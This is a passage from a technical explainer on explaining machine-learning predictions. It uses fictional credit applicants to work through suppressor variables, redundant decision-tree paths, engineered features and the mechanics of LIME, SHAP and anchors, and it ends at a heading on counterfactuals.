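The same thing could happen with credit data. Suppose Nora's card balance in January is the sum of her usual debt and her Christmas spending, and only her usual debt predicts default. A good model would subtract Christmas spending from the balance to estimate the usual debt. Nora's usual debt is $1,000 above average and her Christmas spending is $2,000 above average, so her balance is $3,000 above average.

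An ordinary explainer doesn't remove the suppressor. For each feature *j* of a linear model, the standard form of SHAP gives the Shapley value that one can work out by hand:

wⱼ × (xⱼ − mean of xⱼ).

For Nora, this is +$3,000 for the balance and −$2,000 for Christmas spending, so her estimated debt is $1,000 above the average. The attributions are faithful, because the model does subtract $2,000. But a loan officer could easily conclude that people who spend more at Christmas are safer borrowers, which is false. Nora could not improve her score by spending more, either. Spending another $500 next Christmas would also raise her balance by $500, and the model's estimate would stay the same.

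Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out what a range of explainers do in a classification problem of this kind. In their version, the noise in the two features has correlation *c* and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, and the best weights are in the ratio

w₂ / w₁ = −c × s₁ / s₂.

The suppressor has zero weight only if the correlation is zero. Otherwise, LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations all involve the suppressor. LIME fits a linear model to one that is already linear, so it recovers roughly the same weights. The nearest counterfactual changes both features.

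A variant of SHAP that allows for correlations between features doesn't solve the problem either. If usual debt and Christmas spending are normally distributed with equal variance, this variant attributes +$1,250 to Nora's balance and −$250 to her Christmas spending, so the suppressor's attribution is smaller but still not zero. Haufe and colleagues' pattern gives the suppressor zero, as do a few other methods that use the statistics of the data.

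Wilming and colleagues judge the explainers by what they call a tentative definition of importance, under which a feature can be important only if it is statistically associated with the target. That standard is sensible for a scientist searching for signs of a disease, but not for a bank that has to report how its model computed a score. An explanation that left out Christmas spending would hide a subtraction that the model performs.

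*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) gives the example of a disease marker whose normal level differs between men and women. A model can diagnose the disease more accurately by subtracting the normal level for the patient's sex, even if the disease is equally common in both sexes. The paper concludes that such cases refute the common belief that linear models are easy to interpret. This is too sweeping, because the weights (1, −1) are clear as instructions for a calculation. However, a reader cannot safely treat them as facts about patients or borrowers.

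### Unneeded steps in decision trees

A decision tree can still need an explainer, even though it has no weights to misread and each case passes through only some of its tests. The path a case takes often contains more tests than are needed to explain the prediction.

Suppose the bank approves anyone who owns a house (x₁ = 1) or has a guarantor (x₂ = 1). A decision tree for this rule might test x₁ first and test x₂ only if x₁ = 0. An applicant with a guarantor but no house, (0, 1), follows the path "no house, guarantor, approved". The guarantor alone was enough, so it would be absurd to tell the applicant that the bank approved the loan partly because she doesn't own a house.

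Reordering the tests doesn't help. If the tree tests for a guarantor first, a homeowner without a guarantor gets the path "no guarantor, house, approved". Every tree for this rule has an unneeded test on some path. The problem gets worse with more alternatives. If any one of 20 conditions is enough for approval, some applicant's path lists 19 failed conditions before the one that led to approval.

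Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, define more exactly what an explanation needs to contain. Take an input v for which the model κ outputs class c. A set X of features is sufficient if

for every input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then κ(x) = c.

A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their present values guarantees the model's output, whatever values the other features take. The paper's explanations are sufficient sets that would no longer be sufficient if any feature were removed.

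One example is a textbook tree that predicts whether someone will read or skip an online post. It predicts "reads" for short posts that start a new thread and for short follow-up posts by a known author, and "skips" for everything else. For a short follow-up post by a known author, the path through the tree includes all three facts. But the tree would also predict "reads" if the post had started a new thread, so an explanation doesn't need to mention that it is a follow-up.

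A program can find such steps without trying every possible input. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) describes a test that uses the paths to the opposite outcome. One can drop a step if each of those paths still contradicts at least one of the remaining steps. In the textbook tree, two paths lead to "skips":

- the post is long;
- the post is short, a follow-up, and by an unknown author.

We can drop "follow-up" because "short" still contradicts the path for long posts and "known author" still contradicts the path for unknown authors. We have to keep both "short" and "known author", since dropping either would leave one of those paths with nothing to contradict it.

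Izza and colleagues found unneeded steps almost everywhere they looked, including in trees from several learning algorithms and in trees that researchers and textbook authors had published as examples. Even trees that an algorithm had optimised to be both accurate and small, the kind Rudin recommends, had them. The unneeded steps could make up a large part of a path. Izza and colleagues also proved that only a very restricted class of functions has trees with no unneeded steps, and they think a tree learned in practice is very unlikely to represent one of those functions.

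Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees should not be considered interpretable if that means that their paths are succinct explanations. A path is still an accurate record of the tests that the tree carried out, and an auditor checking the software may want exactly that. But Izza and colleagues warn that unneeded conditions could distract a physician from the symptoms that decided the diagnosis. Removing these conditions takes an extra program, but it runs in negligible time. Its result is exact, so it avoids Rudin's objection that explanations of black boxes must be wrong somewhere.

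The definition of sufficiency has a weakness, because it covers every combination of values, including ones that never occur. A step may therefore have to stay in an explanation only because of an imaginary applicant, such as one with ten late payments and no credit history.

### Questions that are hard to compute

Izza and colleagues' method finds an explanation from which no part can be removed, but a shorter one may exist. Suppose the bank approves people who own a house, and also people who have both a guarantor and a steady job. For an applicant with all three, "house" is a sufficient reason, and so is "guarantor and job". No part can be removed from either, but the first is shorter. Finding the shortest sufficient reason is hard even for a decision tree.

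Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, measured how hard such questions are for different kinds of model with yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no output. A question counts as tractable here if an algorithm can always answer it in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Nobody knows such an algorithm for NP-complete questions, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. They believe that #P-complete questions, the counterpart for counting, are harder still.

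| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest number of features that would have to change to reverse the decision? | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Are these features sufficient for the decision? | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete (about as hard as NP-complete) |
| What is the shortest sufficient reason? | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete (believed harder than NP-complete) |
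| With some features fixed, how many of the possible inputs get a "yes"? | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

A shortest sufficient reason is easy to find for a linear model, such as a points-based scorecard. Suppose approval requires 6 points, and a house is worth 5, a steady job 3, a guarantor 1 and a savings account 1. An applicant has everything except the savings account. An algorithm can add her features from most points to fewest until approval is certain. The house alone guarantees only 5 points, but the house and the job guarantee 8, so "house and job" is a shortest sufficient reason. A tree has no such fixed order, because the importance of one answer depends on the others.

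With a linear model, it is hard to count how many possible inputs get a given decision when many features are open. This scorecard approves seven of the eight possible applicants with a house, all except the one who has nothing else. But 50 open features give more than a quadrillion combinations, and no known method counts the approved ones quickly for every set of weights. In a decision tree, one can count them branch by branch and add up the results.

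The difficulty is smaller in practice than the table suggests. Barceló and colleagues show that an algorithm can efficiently approximate the count for linear models, though not for neural networks under standard assumptions. If the weights are small whole numbers, as on many scorecards, an algorithm can compute the exact count quickly. The count also treats every combination as equally likely, which is unrealistic for credit records. An auditor who wants to know how many homeowners the bank approves would learn more by running the model on real applications, which is easy for any model.

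These results support the common view that trees and linear models are easier to explain than neural networks, but whether a tree or a linear model is easier depends on the question. A bank that expects customers to ask for the shortest reason has a reason to choose a linear model, while one that expects questions about whole groups has a reason to choose a tree. Barceló and colleagues do not claim to have measured human understanding. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) later applied the same kind of analysis to combinations of several models, and *Additive Models Explained* (2025) applied it to additive models.

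The hardness results also concern the worst case. If a tree uses 12 features, a program can find the shortest reason by checking all 4,096 subsets. With 200 features, there are too many subsets to check, so the bank may have to accept a reason that has no unneeded parts but isn't necessarily the shortest.

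## What does an explainer do when the inputs are engineered features?

Developers usually transform raw data into engineered features before giving it to a model. They may replace income with its logarithm, divide debt by income, or combine twenty credit-file entries into a few weighted sums. An explainer that examines only the final model has to describe the model's output in terms of these features. A loan applicant might learn that "log-income" raised her score by 0.19, which she would struggle to use.

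Even a linear model loses decomposability when its features are heavily engineered, because a weight has an intuitive meaning only if its feature does. Lipton points out that linear models often need such features to predict about as well as neural networks, which usually work on raw or lightly processed data.

In *Modeling Missing Data in Clinical Time Series with RNNs*, Lipton, Kale and Wetzel (2016) used data from 10,401 patient stays at a children's intensive care unit in Los Angeles to predict 128 diagnoses from 13 measurements, such as heart rate and blood glucose.

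| Model | Inputs | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 936 hourly values and markers for missing values | 0.824 |
| Logistic regression | 1,040 engineered features | 0.847 |
| Recurrent neural network, which reads a series step by step | Hourly values and markers for missing values | 0.873 |

Engineering the features closed about half the gap between logistic regression and the network. Some features are easy to understand, such as a patient's highest heart rate in the last 12 hours, but others are not, such as the standard deviation of a marker for missing measurements, which is highest when staff took a measurement in exactly half of the hours. The network is a black box, but an explainer can at least describe its predictions in terms of heart rate and glucose.

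Neural networks don't always avoid the problem, however. A simpler network in the same experiments also improved with engineered features, from 0.842 to 0.867.

### One input in two features

An engineered feature can also hide part of an input's effect. Suppose the bank uses this linear model:

score = 2 × log₁₀(income) − 3 × (debt / income)

Nora owes $20,000, and her income rises from $40,000 to $50,000.

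| | Income $40,000 | Income $50,000 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × log₁₀(income) | 9.204 | 9.398 | +0.194 |
| −3 × (debt / income) | −1.500 | −1.200 | +0.300 |
| Score | 7.704 | 8.198 | +0.494 |

The raise increases her score by about 0.49. Someone who wants to know how much it helped will probably look at log-income, which accounts for only 0.19. The explainer attributes the other 0.30 to the debt ratio, because a higher income also lowers that ratio.

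The 0.19 is the effect of raising log-income while the debt ratio stays at 0.5. The ratio would stay there only if Nora's debt grew to $25,000 along with her income. The attribution is faithful to the final model, but it describes a change that Nora didn't ask about.

### Child-welfare screening

In a real case from a Colorado county, the model was simple and the features were the main obstacle. The county's child-welfare department was introducing the model to help social workers decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. *Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a lasso regression, a linear model that gives many features a weight of zero. It used 461 features to estimate the likelihood that a child would be taken from home within two years, and staff saw the result as a score from 1 to 20.

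The researchers worked for a year with 19 social workers and supervisors who screen such reports. They built a tool called Sibyl that displays SHAP attributions for each case, and 13 screeners tried it on real case descriptions with simulated data. The screeners found the attributions helpful in 92% of 73 case analyses, while a "sandbox" for changing features and watching the score helped in only 16%.

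Many of the screeners' difficulties came from the features. The model received the child's age both as a number and as a set of yes-or-no features, such as "child is less than 1 year old". One of the yes-or-no features could have a large attribution while the numeric age had none. In the sandbox, a screener could change the age without changing the age group, creating a description of a child who could not exist. Screeners also disliked working out what "true" and "false" meant for each feature.

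Zytek and colleagues fixed these problems by merging the age features and adding up their attributions, and by replacing "child has siblings: false" with "child does not have siblings". They also cut the default list to ten features. But one screener objected that missing birth dates for two parents appeared to lower the risk a lot, "which I can't imagine is protective." Better wording can't resolve this objection, because the screener understood the feature and doubted that it should matter.

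The study relied on comments and self-reported confidence, so it identifies what confused the screeners but not whether the changes led to better decisions.

### What makes a feature understandable?

After working in child welfare and four other fields, Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022), in *The Need for Interpretable Features*, concluded that "interpretable feature" is too vague a term. They proposed a list of separate properties and matched them to the people who need them:

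| Property | Meaning | Example | Mainly for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive | Correlates with the target | Horsepower, for a car's top speed | Developers |
| Model-compatible | Has a format the model accepts | A number instead of the word "blue" | Developers |
| Model-ready | Has the exact format used in training | Standardised horsepower | Developers |
| Readable | Uses words or codes its readers know | "Age", but not "x12" | Decision-makers |
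| Human-worded | Uses its readers' natural phrasing | "The child has no siblings" | Decision-makers |
| Understandable | Refers to a real quantity that people can reason about | Age, but not log(humidity) | Decision-makers |
| Meaningful | Has a believable connection to the target | Horsepower, but not a missing birth date | Everyone |
| Abstract concept | Combines measurements into a familiar idea | "Participation" in an online course | Everyone |
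| Trackable | Comes with the raw data behind it | Average heart rate, shown with the recording | Everyone |
| Simulatable | People could recompute it from the raw data | Total miles travelled per year | Everyone |

A feature can have some of these properties without the others. "Log-income" is readable and predictive, but most applicants can't reason about it. The debt ratio is also engineered, yet bankers use it every day. Lipton uses "simulatable" to describe whole models, but here it describes a single feature.

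The properties that features should have also depend on the user's task. Security analysts looking for malware preferred the original network logs to features computed from them, because they needed to investigate the specific addresses a machine had contacted. People monitoring satellites wanted to know which values were real and which a program had filled in.

### Explaining the whole pipeline

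An explainer can report on raw inputs if it treats the data preparation as part of the model. Write T for the preparation, which turns a raw record x into engineered features, and g for the trained model. The bank's score is then

f(x) = g(T(x)).

The bank gives the explainer f instead of g. To explain Nora's score, the explainer

1. changes one or more of her raw inputs, such as her income;
2. runs T again, which updates both log-income and the debt ratio;
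3. feeds the new features to g and records the score;
4. repeats this as often as its method requires and computes the explanation from the recorded scores.

In the example, this gives the full effect of 0.49. In a sandbox like Sibyl's, it would update the age group whenever someone changed the age.

Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, used this design for a model that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. The model received 106 columns, but the explainers worked on 12 readable ones. Otherwise, occupation alone would have had 15 separate attributions. (LIME goes further and lets the explanation use a representation that is separate from the model's inputs.)

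The method needs the preparation code as well as the model and can take many runs. It also rules out fast explainers that work only on one type of model, such as decision trees. Developers therefore often explain g and then convert the attributions, which is easy for some kinds of preparation and hard for others.

Transforming a single input in a way that can be undone exactly, such as taking its logarithm or converting it from dollars to euros, doesn't change its Shapley value. Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2021) prove this in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*. If log-income is the only feature that uses income, the explainer can relabel log-income's attribution as "income". The bank's model doesn't meet this condition because the debt ratio also uses income.

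Many models accept only numbers, so developers replace a category such as housing with separate columns for "owns", "rents", and "other". The column that matches the applicant's housing contains 1 and the rest contain 0. This is called one-hot encoding, and it can lead an explainer to list the same fact twice. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a non-smoker whose low cancer risk is attributed to both "smoker = no" and the absence of "smoker = yes".

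The usual remedy is to add up the columns' attributions. For a linear model like the one in Colorado, the sum equals the category's attribution. For other models the sum is generally wrong, and *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) calls the practice "a common misconception".

Suppose a model approves an applicant only if "has a job" is 1, "owns" is 1, and "rents" is 0. We compare an employed homeowner with an unemployed renter. All three columns have to change before the model approves, so each gets a Shapley value of 1/3, and housing gets 2/3. If the explainer instead switches both housing columns together, only job and housing have to change, and each gets 1/2. Adding up the separate column values overstates the importance of housing because it counts housing twice. Switching the columns separately also makes the explainer query the model about people who both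 own and rent.

Amoukou and colleagues recommend treating the columns as one group, which gives the correct value of 1/2. In their simulations, adding up the columns' separate attributions could give a total with the wrong sign.

**Principal components.** A principal component is a weighted sum of inputs that a statistical procedure chooses to capture as much of their variation as possible. With two positively correlated inputs, debt and late payments, each measured in standard deviations from its average, the components are

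A = 0.707 × debt + 0.707 × late payments

B = 0.707 × debt − 0.707 × late payments

Suppose the bank's score is −3A + B. Nora is one standard deviation above average on debt and two above on late payments, so A contributes −6.36 and B contributes −0.71. These numbers would mean nothing to her. To map them back, we substitute the formulas for A and B into the score:

score = −1.41 × debt − 2.83 × late payments

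Nora's debt contributes −1.41 and her late payments −5.66. The total is still −7.07. The same calculation works for any number of components, as long as the model that uses them is linear.

### Features that come from other models

Sometimes an engineered feature is itself a prediction. A bank may buy a credit score from one company and a fraud score from another, and use both as inputs to its own model. The bank's explainer will then show that the credit score mattered, but an applicant learns very little from that. The bank also can't explain the whole pipeline directly, because the other companies keep their models secret.

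Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, developed a method for this situation. It compares the applicant with another person, and passes attributions back one model at a time:

attribution of input j = sum over scores k of Aₖ × (cⱼₖ / Δₖ)

Here Aₖ is the attribution of score k in the bank's model, Δₖ is the difference between the two people's scores, and cⱼₖ is the part of that difference due to input j. If the credit score has an attribution of −0.6, and late payments account for two thirds of the difference in credit scores, then they receive −0.4. The method repeats this for many comparison people and averages the results. The bank sends each company the attribution of that company's score, and the company sends back attributions for its own inputs, so nobody has to disclose a model.

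Chen and colleagues tested this on the home-equity credit data by training separate fraud, credit and bank models. The fraud and credit scores were among the bank model's most important features. Passing the attributions back to the inputs of the fraud and credit models showed that the fraud score relied heavily on the age of the applicant's oldest account, and the credit score on how recently the applicant had been delinquent.

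The method is exact if the last model is linear, but otherwise it may not be. Suppose a bank approves anyone whose total income is at least $30,000. An applicant has $30,000 in wages and $10,000 in rental income, and we compare him with someone who has no income. Rental income doesn't change the decision, with or without the wages, so the true Shapley values are 1 for wages and 0 for rental income. The method instead gives total income an attribution of 1 and divides it in proportion to the two amounts, so rental income gets 0.25. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method lacks some guarantees of exact Shapley values, and suggest using exact methods or interpretable models for high-stakes decisions when feasible.

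### When there is no unique way back

Some transformations mix raw inputs so that the engineered feature's attribution doesn't determine theirs. Suppose Nora now earns $50,000 and owes $20,000, and we use the bank's original formula to compare her with an applicant who earns $40,000 and owes $10,000. Nora's score is 0.256 lower. In the final model, log-income contributes +0.194 to this difference and the debt ratio contributes −0.450. Because the ratio depends on both debt and income, its attribution doesn't determine how much of the −0.450 is due to her debt.

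The answer depends on which input we change first:

| Order | Income | Debt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income first, then debt | +0.344 | −0.600 | −0.256 |
| Debt first, then income | +0.494 | −0.750 | −0.256 |
| Average of both (Shapley value) | +0.419 | −0.675 | −0.256 |

A higher income helps more when the debt divided by it is larger, so the credit it gets depends on which input is changed first. Shapley values average over all orders of changing the inputs. This convention is reasonable, but nothing in the model makes it more correct than the others. The bank can avoid choosing a convention by answering a narrower question, such as what Nora's score would be if she still earned $40,000.

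Counterfactuals have a different problem when a transformation discards information, because many raw inputs can produce the same feature values. An average heart rate of 90 could come from a steady pulse or from one that swung between 60 and 120. If an explainer finds that a patient's prediction would change at an average of 80, many different recordings would have that average. Keeping only the first few principal components causes the same problem. An explainer that searches over raw inputs can find a specific record that changes the decision, but it still has to choose among many such records.

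Grouping ages into bins also discards information. Patel kept the census model fixed and replaced each person's age with the midpoint of one of three equally wide bins, so that everyone under 41 became 29.2 years old. The predicted class changed for only 5.8% of people, and the three most important features usually stayed the same, but the attribution of age typically shifted by about 5% of the total size of all attributions. For KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that works on any model, Patel proved that binning ages this way is the same as explaining the original model with everyone's age rounded, so a 38-year-old would receive an explanation that is correct for someone aged 29.2.

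### Pyreal

Converting explanations by hand takes a lot of code, and developers have to rewrite it whenever they change the explainer or the data preparation. Zytek, Wang and colleagues (2023) automated the work in *Pyreal*, a Python library that keeps track of four "feature spaces", or formats for the same data. For the location of a block of houses in California, they could be:

| Feature space | Purpose | Example |
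|---|---|---|
| Original | How the data arrive | Latitude 37.7, longitude −122.5 |
| Model-ready | What the model needs | "Neighbourhood is Oceanview" = true |
| Algorithm-ready | What the explainer needs | Neighbourhood = Oceanview |
| Interpretable | What people see | Oceanview (San Francisco) |

Pyreal first converts the original data to the algorithm-ready format, so that the explainer can change a house's neighbourhood without putting the house in two neighbourhoods at once. Whenever the explainer queries the model, Pyreal converts the data to the model-ready format. It then converts the explanation back to the original format by undoing the steps that made it harder to read, and finally converts it to the interpretable format. It converts the feature values of the case in the same way, so a reader sees a median income of $34,231 instead of a standardised 1.23.

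Each conversion depends on the type of explanation. To undo standardisation, Pyreal leaves attributions as they are but converts the values in a counterfactual back to their original units. For one-hot columns, it adds up the attributions or, in a counterfactual, restores the category. If no conversion exists, as with the attribution of an aggregated feature, Pyreal skips the step or stops converting. Adding up the columns' attributions has the weakness described above when the model isn't linear. Zytek and colleagues leave a formal check of the converted explanations' fidelity to future work.

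In a user test, 94 people recruited online rated explanations of house-price and student-performance models from 1 (not at all useful) to 5 (extremely useful). Each person saw Pyreal's explanations for one model and unconverted explanations for the other.

| Participants | Pyreal | Unconverted |
|---|---|---|
| No real-estate experience, little data experience (28) | 3.06 | 2.40 |
| No real-estate experience, more data experience (36) | 2.73 | 3.01 |
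| Real-estate experience (30, house prices only) | 2.88 | 2.72 |

Pyreal helped its intended audience most, people who know little about data. In that group, 21 of the 23 people who criticised an unconverted explanation had trouble with its features or normalised values, and one asked what "−0.58 bedrooms" meant. Even the converted version confused some real-estate professionals, who wondered how a house could have 190 bedrooms, because each row described a block of houses.

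In a second study, 20 people compared both versions side by side. The 12 with little data experience chose Pyreal's version in 110 of 120 comparisons, and the other eight chose it in 61 of 80. This makes the lower rating from experienced participants in the first study harder to interpret. Both studies measured how useful people found the explanations, which may differ from how well they understood the model.

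Seven people with some machine-learning experience also tried programming with Pyreal. On average, they rated it 3.14 out of 5 for usefulness and 3.42 for ease of learning. The library took at most 9% longer than hand-written code that produced the same explanations.

### Using more understandable features

The bank could avoid most of these conversions by training its model on features that people already understand. How much accuracy it would lose depends on the model and the feature. In the intensive care study, logistic regression's AUC was 0.023 lower with hourly values than with engineered features. When Patel retrained the census model with age in bins, its AUC fell only from 0.9138 to 0.9126. Replacing log-income with income has essentially no effect on a decision tree's accuracy, because the tree can split applicants at $40,000 either way. A linear model, however, may need the logarithm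 to capture how an extra $10,000 matters less to someone who is already rich.

Some engineered features are easier to understand than the raw data. Zytek and colleagues found that child-welfare screeners relied on age groups such as infant, toddler and teenager, which match stages of development. They recommend such groups over equal-width bins, and suggest adding up closely related counts, such as referrals for different kinds of abuse.

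But simpler features can hide what a model does. Hwang and colleagues retrained an income model with age grouped into bins and found that, for some people, age moved by as many as 20 places in the ranking of important features. Zytek and colleagues warn that a developer could conceal a model's use of race by including it in a broad feature called "socioeconomic factors". They also warn that a model limited to features people find meaningful can't discover patterns nobody expected. A bank that dropped every feature its loan officers found odd might lose some accurate predictors along with the misleading ones.

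## How does an explainer answer a question about one prediction?

To explain one prediction, an explainer runs the model on altered versions of the input and compares the outputs. LIME, SHAP, anchors and counterfactual searches all do this, but they alter the input in different ways and give different kinds of answer.

Suppose the bank scores Omar, another fictional applicant, with a small model that uses only his income and his debt. An explainer can hide either feature and record the score:

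| Known features | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.20 |
| Income only | 0.50 |
| Debt only | 0.30 |
| Income and debt | 0.80 |

Omar's income raises the score by 0.30 if his debt is hidden and by 0.50 if it isn't. LIME and SHAP must each give income a single number, which can't describe both effects.

### LIME

LIME fits a linear surrogate to the model's behaviour near the input. In the notation of Ribeiro and colleagues, the explanation of an input x is the surrogate g that minimises

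L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g),

where f is the model, πₓ is a weight that is larger for inputs closer to x, L is the weighted squared difference between the outputs of f and g, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. To find g, LIME

1. divides the input into parts that a person would recognise, such as the words of a sentence or patches of similar pixels ("superpixels") in a photograph;
2. makes altered copies of the input by removing random parts;
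3. runs the model on every copy;
4. gives each copy the weight exp(−D² / σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood;
5. selects at most K parts and fits a linear model to the weighted results.

The coefficients of this linear model are the explanation.

How an explainer divides an input into parts limits what its explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tone belongs to the whole picture, so a list of present and absent patches cannot convey it.

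The width of the neighbourhood affects the numbers. Suppose LIME gives Omar's full application a weight of 1, the copies with one hidden feature a weight of 1/2, and the copy with both hidden a weight of 1/4. The best-fitting linear model is then

0.11 + 0.43 × (income known) + 0.23 × (debt known).

If LIME weighted all four rows equally, the coefficients would be 0.40 and 0.20. With a very narrow neighbourhood, they would approach 0.50 and 0.30, even though Omar and the model are the same.

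In a larger model, the width of the sampling distribution can also change which features appear in the explanation. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, generated data with eight features and used a decision tree to divide it into six regions, with three features determining the label within each region. They trained a random forest on the data and ran LIME 100 times on one point from each region. For tabular data, LIME by default draws altered inputs from a normal distribution as wide as the training data. With this setting, LIME mostly selected the features that the tree used to separate the regions, and in several regions it missed the ones that mattered locally. When Zhang and colleagues made the distribution ten times narrower for one such point, LIME found the three local features. A user who doesn't know the width can't tell whether LIME has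 selected the features that separate the regions or the ones that matter locally.

The limit K sets the length of the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues first choose K features with lasso regression, then refit the coefficients using only those features. The explanation therefore omits effects that depend on the other features. Even without this limit, a linear explanation may fit poorly if the model is highly nonlinear near x. LIME can measure the misfit on its altered copies of x, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing it to the user.

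LIME draws its copies at random, so a second run can give a different answer. *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (Chugh, Prasad and Shah, 2026) compared the five most important features across repeated runs using Jaccard similarity, the number of features that two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. LIME scored between 0.65 and 0.77 on four tables. Two lists of five that share four features score 0.67, so on most of these tables two runs typically disagreed about roughly one feature in five.

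Chugh and colleagues' own method, EAGLE, chooses each batch of altered inputs to reduce the remaining uncertainty about the coefficients as much as possible. It scored between 0.78 and 0.82 on the same tables. But with 500 altered inputs, it took 8.2 seconds per explanation on the COMPAS data, compared with 0.11 seconds for LIME. Chugh and colleagues also showed that the number of altered inputs EAGLE needs grows in proportion to the number of features, and that halving the error takes about four times as many inputs.

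### SHAP

SHAP reports the Shapley value of each feature. If v(S) is the model's output when only the features in the set S are known, the attribution of feature i among d features is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum covers every set S that doesn't contain i. The second bracket is the change in output when feature i joins the set. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The formula therefore reveals the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one adds.

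There are two orders for Omar:

| Order | Income adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30 | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 |
| Debt first | 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50 | 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The starting value of 0.20 and the two attributions add up to Omar's score: 0.20 + 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.80. Income alone adds 0.30 and debt alone adds 0.10. Another 0.20 appears only when both are known, and SHAP divides it equally between them. Someone who sees only the attributions can't tell that any of his score depends on the combination of income and debt.

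Lundberg and Lee justify the formula with three conditions. The attributions must add up to the model's output, and a feature absent from the input must receive zero. If the model changes so that a feature's contribution rises or stays the same in every combination, its attribution must not fall. Shapley values are the only additive attributions that satisfy all three.

Lundberg and Lee also showed that LIME's regression produces Shapley values if one removes the complexity penalty and gives each set S the weight

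(d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|) ],

where C(d, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. They called this method KernelSHAP. With four features, a set of one or three has a weight of 0.25 and a set of two has a weight of 0.125. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, which forces the surrogate to match the model exactly at both ends. LIME's weights favour only copies that resemble the original, and nothing forces an exact match. In the first LIME example, the surrogate gives Omar 0.78 instead of 0.80.

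The three conditions don't determine v(S). Most models can't run with missing features, so the explainer has to fill them in, and there are several ways to do this.

Suppose a model gives applicants a score of 0.80 if they have a high income and 0.40 if they don't, whether or not they own a house. Half of all applicants have a high income and half own a house, but 80% of homeowners have a high income. We want to explain the score of a homeowner with a high income.

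An explainer can draw the hidden values from all applicants. Knowing only that the applicant owns a house then leaves the expected score at the overall average of 0.60, so house ownership gets an attribution of 0 and income gets 0.20. The explainer can instead draw the hidden values from applicants who share this applicant's known values. Knowing that the applicant owns a house then raises the expected score to 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.72. Income now gets 0.14 and house ownership gets 0.06, although the model never uses house ownership.

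Researchers call the first version "marginal" or "interventional" and the second "conditional". Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the conditional version but assume that features are independent when they estimate it, which gives the marginal one. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) describes the difference as one between the information a feature carries and the model's algebraic dependence on it.

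A bank that has to report what its model computed should use the marginal version, because applicants should not be told that owning a house raised their score if the model ignores home ownership. But this version runs the model on unrealistic combinations, such as a 20-year-old with a 30-year credit history, where its output may be arbitrary. A faster alternative replaces each hidden feature with one fixed value, usually the average. The model runs only once per set, but the attributions depend on the chosen value.

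### Anchors

A list of weights doesn't tell Nora which other applicants it applies to. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, proposed explaining a prediction with a rule that is enough to keep the prediction the same almost regardless of the other features. For an input x and a rule A that x satisfies, they define

precision(A) = the probability that the model gives z the same prediction as x, if z satisfies A;

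coverage(A) = the probability that z satisfies A.

Here z is a randomly altered input. Suppose the bank tests the rule "debt ratio above 50% and at least three late payments" on 10,000 altered applications. If 1,200 of them satisfy the rule and the model refuses 1,152 of those, the rule's coverage is 12% and its precision is 96%. A rule is an anchor if its precision reaches a threshold, which was 95% in the paper's experiments.

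One model predicted whether loans on the Lending Club website would go bad. For one loan, the anchor was a FICO credit score of at most 649, which was enough for the model to predict a bad loan. For another, the model predicted a good loan, and the anchor combined a FICO score between 649 and 699 with a loan amount between $5,400 and $10,000.

An anchor is a rule that works as a looser version of the sufficient reasons that Izza and colleagues compute for decision trees. It has to hold only for most of the altered inputs, not for every possible one, so the explainer can find one for any model by sampling. For tables, the explainer keeps the values in the rule and copies the rest from a row of real data. This produces more realistic inputs than drawing every value separately, although the kept and copied values may still not fit together.

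With many features there are too many possible rules to test, so the explainer starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. At each step, it samples more inputs for the rule that currently looks best and its closest rival until it can tell which is better. This avoids wasting model runs on poor candidates. It keeps the ten best candidates at every step. Among the rules that reach the threshold with high probability, it returns the one with the highest coverage.

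Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors with simulated users on three tabular datasets and three kinds of model. They applied each anchor to new cases that satisfied it, and its prediction matched the model's in 93% to 99.7% of them on average. Predictions from LIME's weights, which they applied to every new case, matched in only 66% to 81%. But the anchors covered few cases, on average from 1.1% for a neural network predicting rearrest to about 29% for a model of loans.

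Anchors work worst near a decision boundary, where almost any change to the input reverses the prediction. In the census data that Ribeiro and colleagues used, one man had a 57% estimated probability of earning more than $50,000. His anchor listed nine of his 12 features, including his country, race, age group and occupation. A reader learns little from such a rule except that the case was close, and Ribeiro and colleagues concede that LIME may be more useful for such cases. This weakness matters to a bank because borderline applicants are the most likely to ask for an explanation.

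### Counterfactuals

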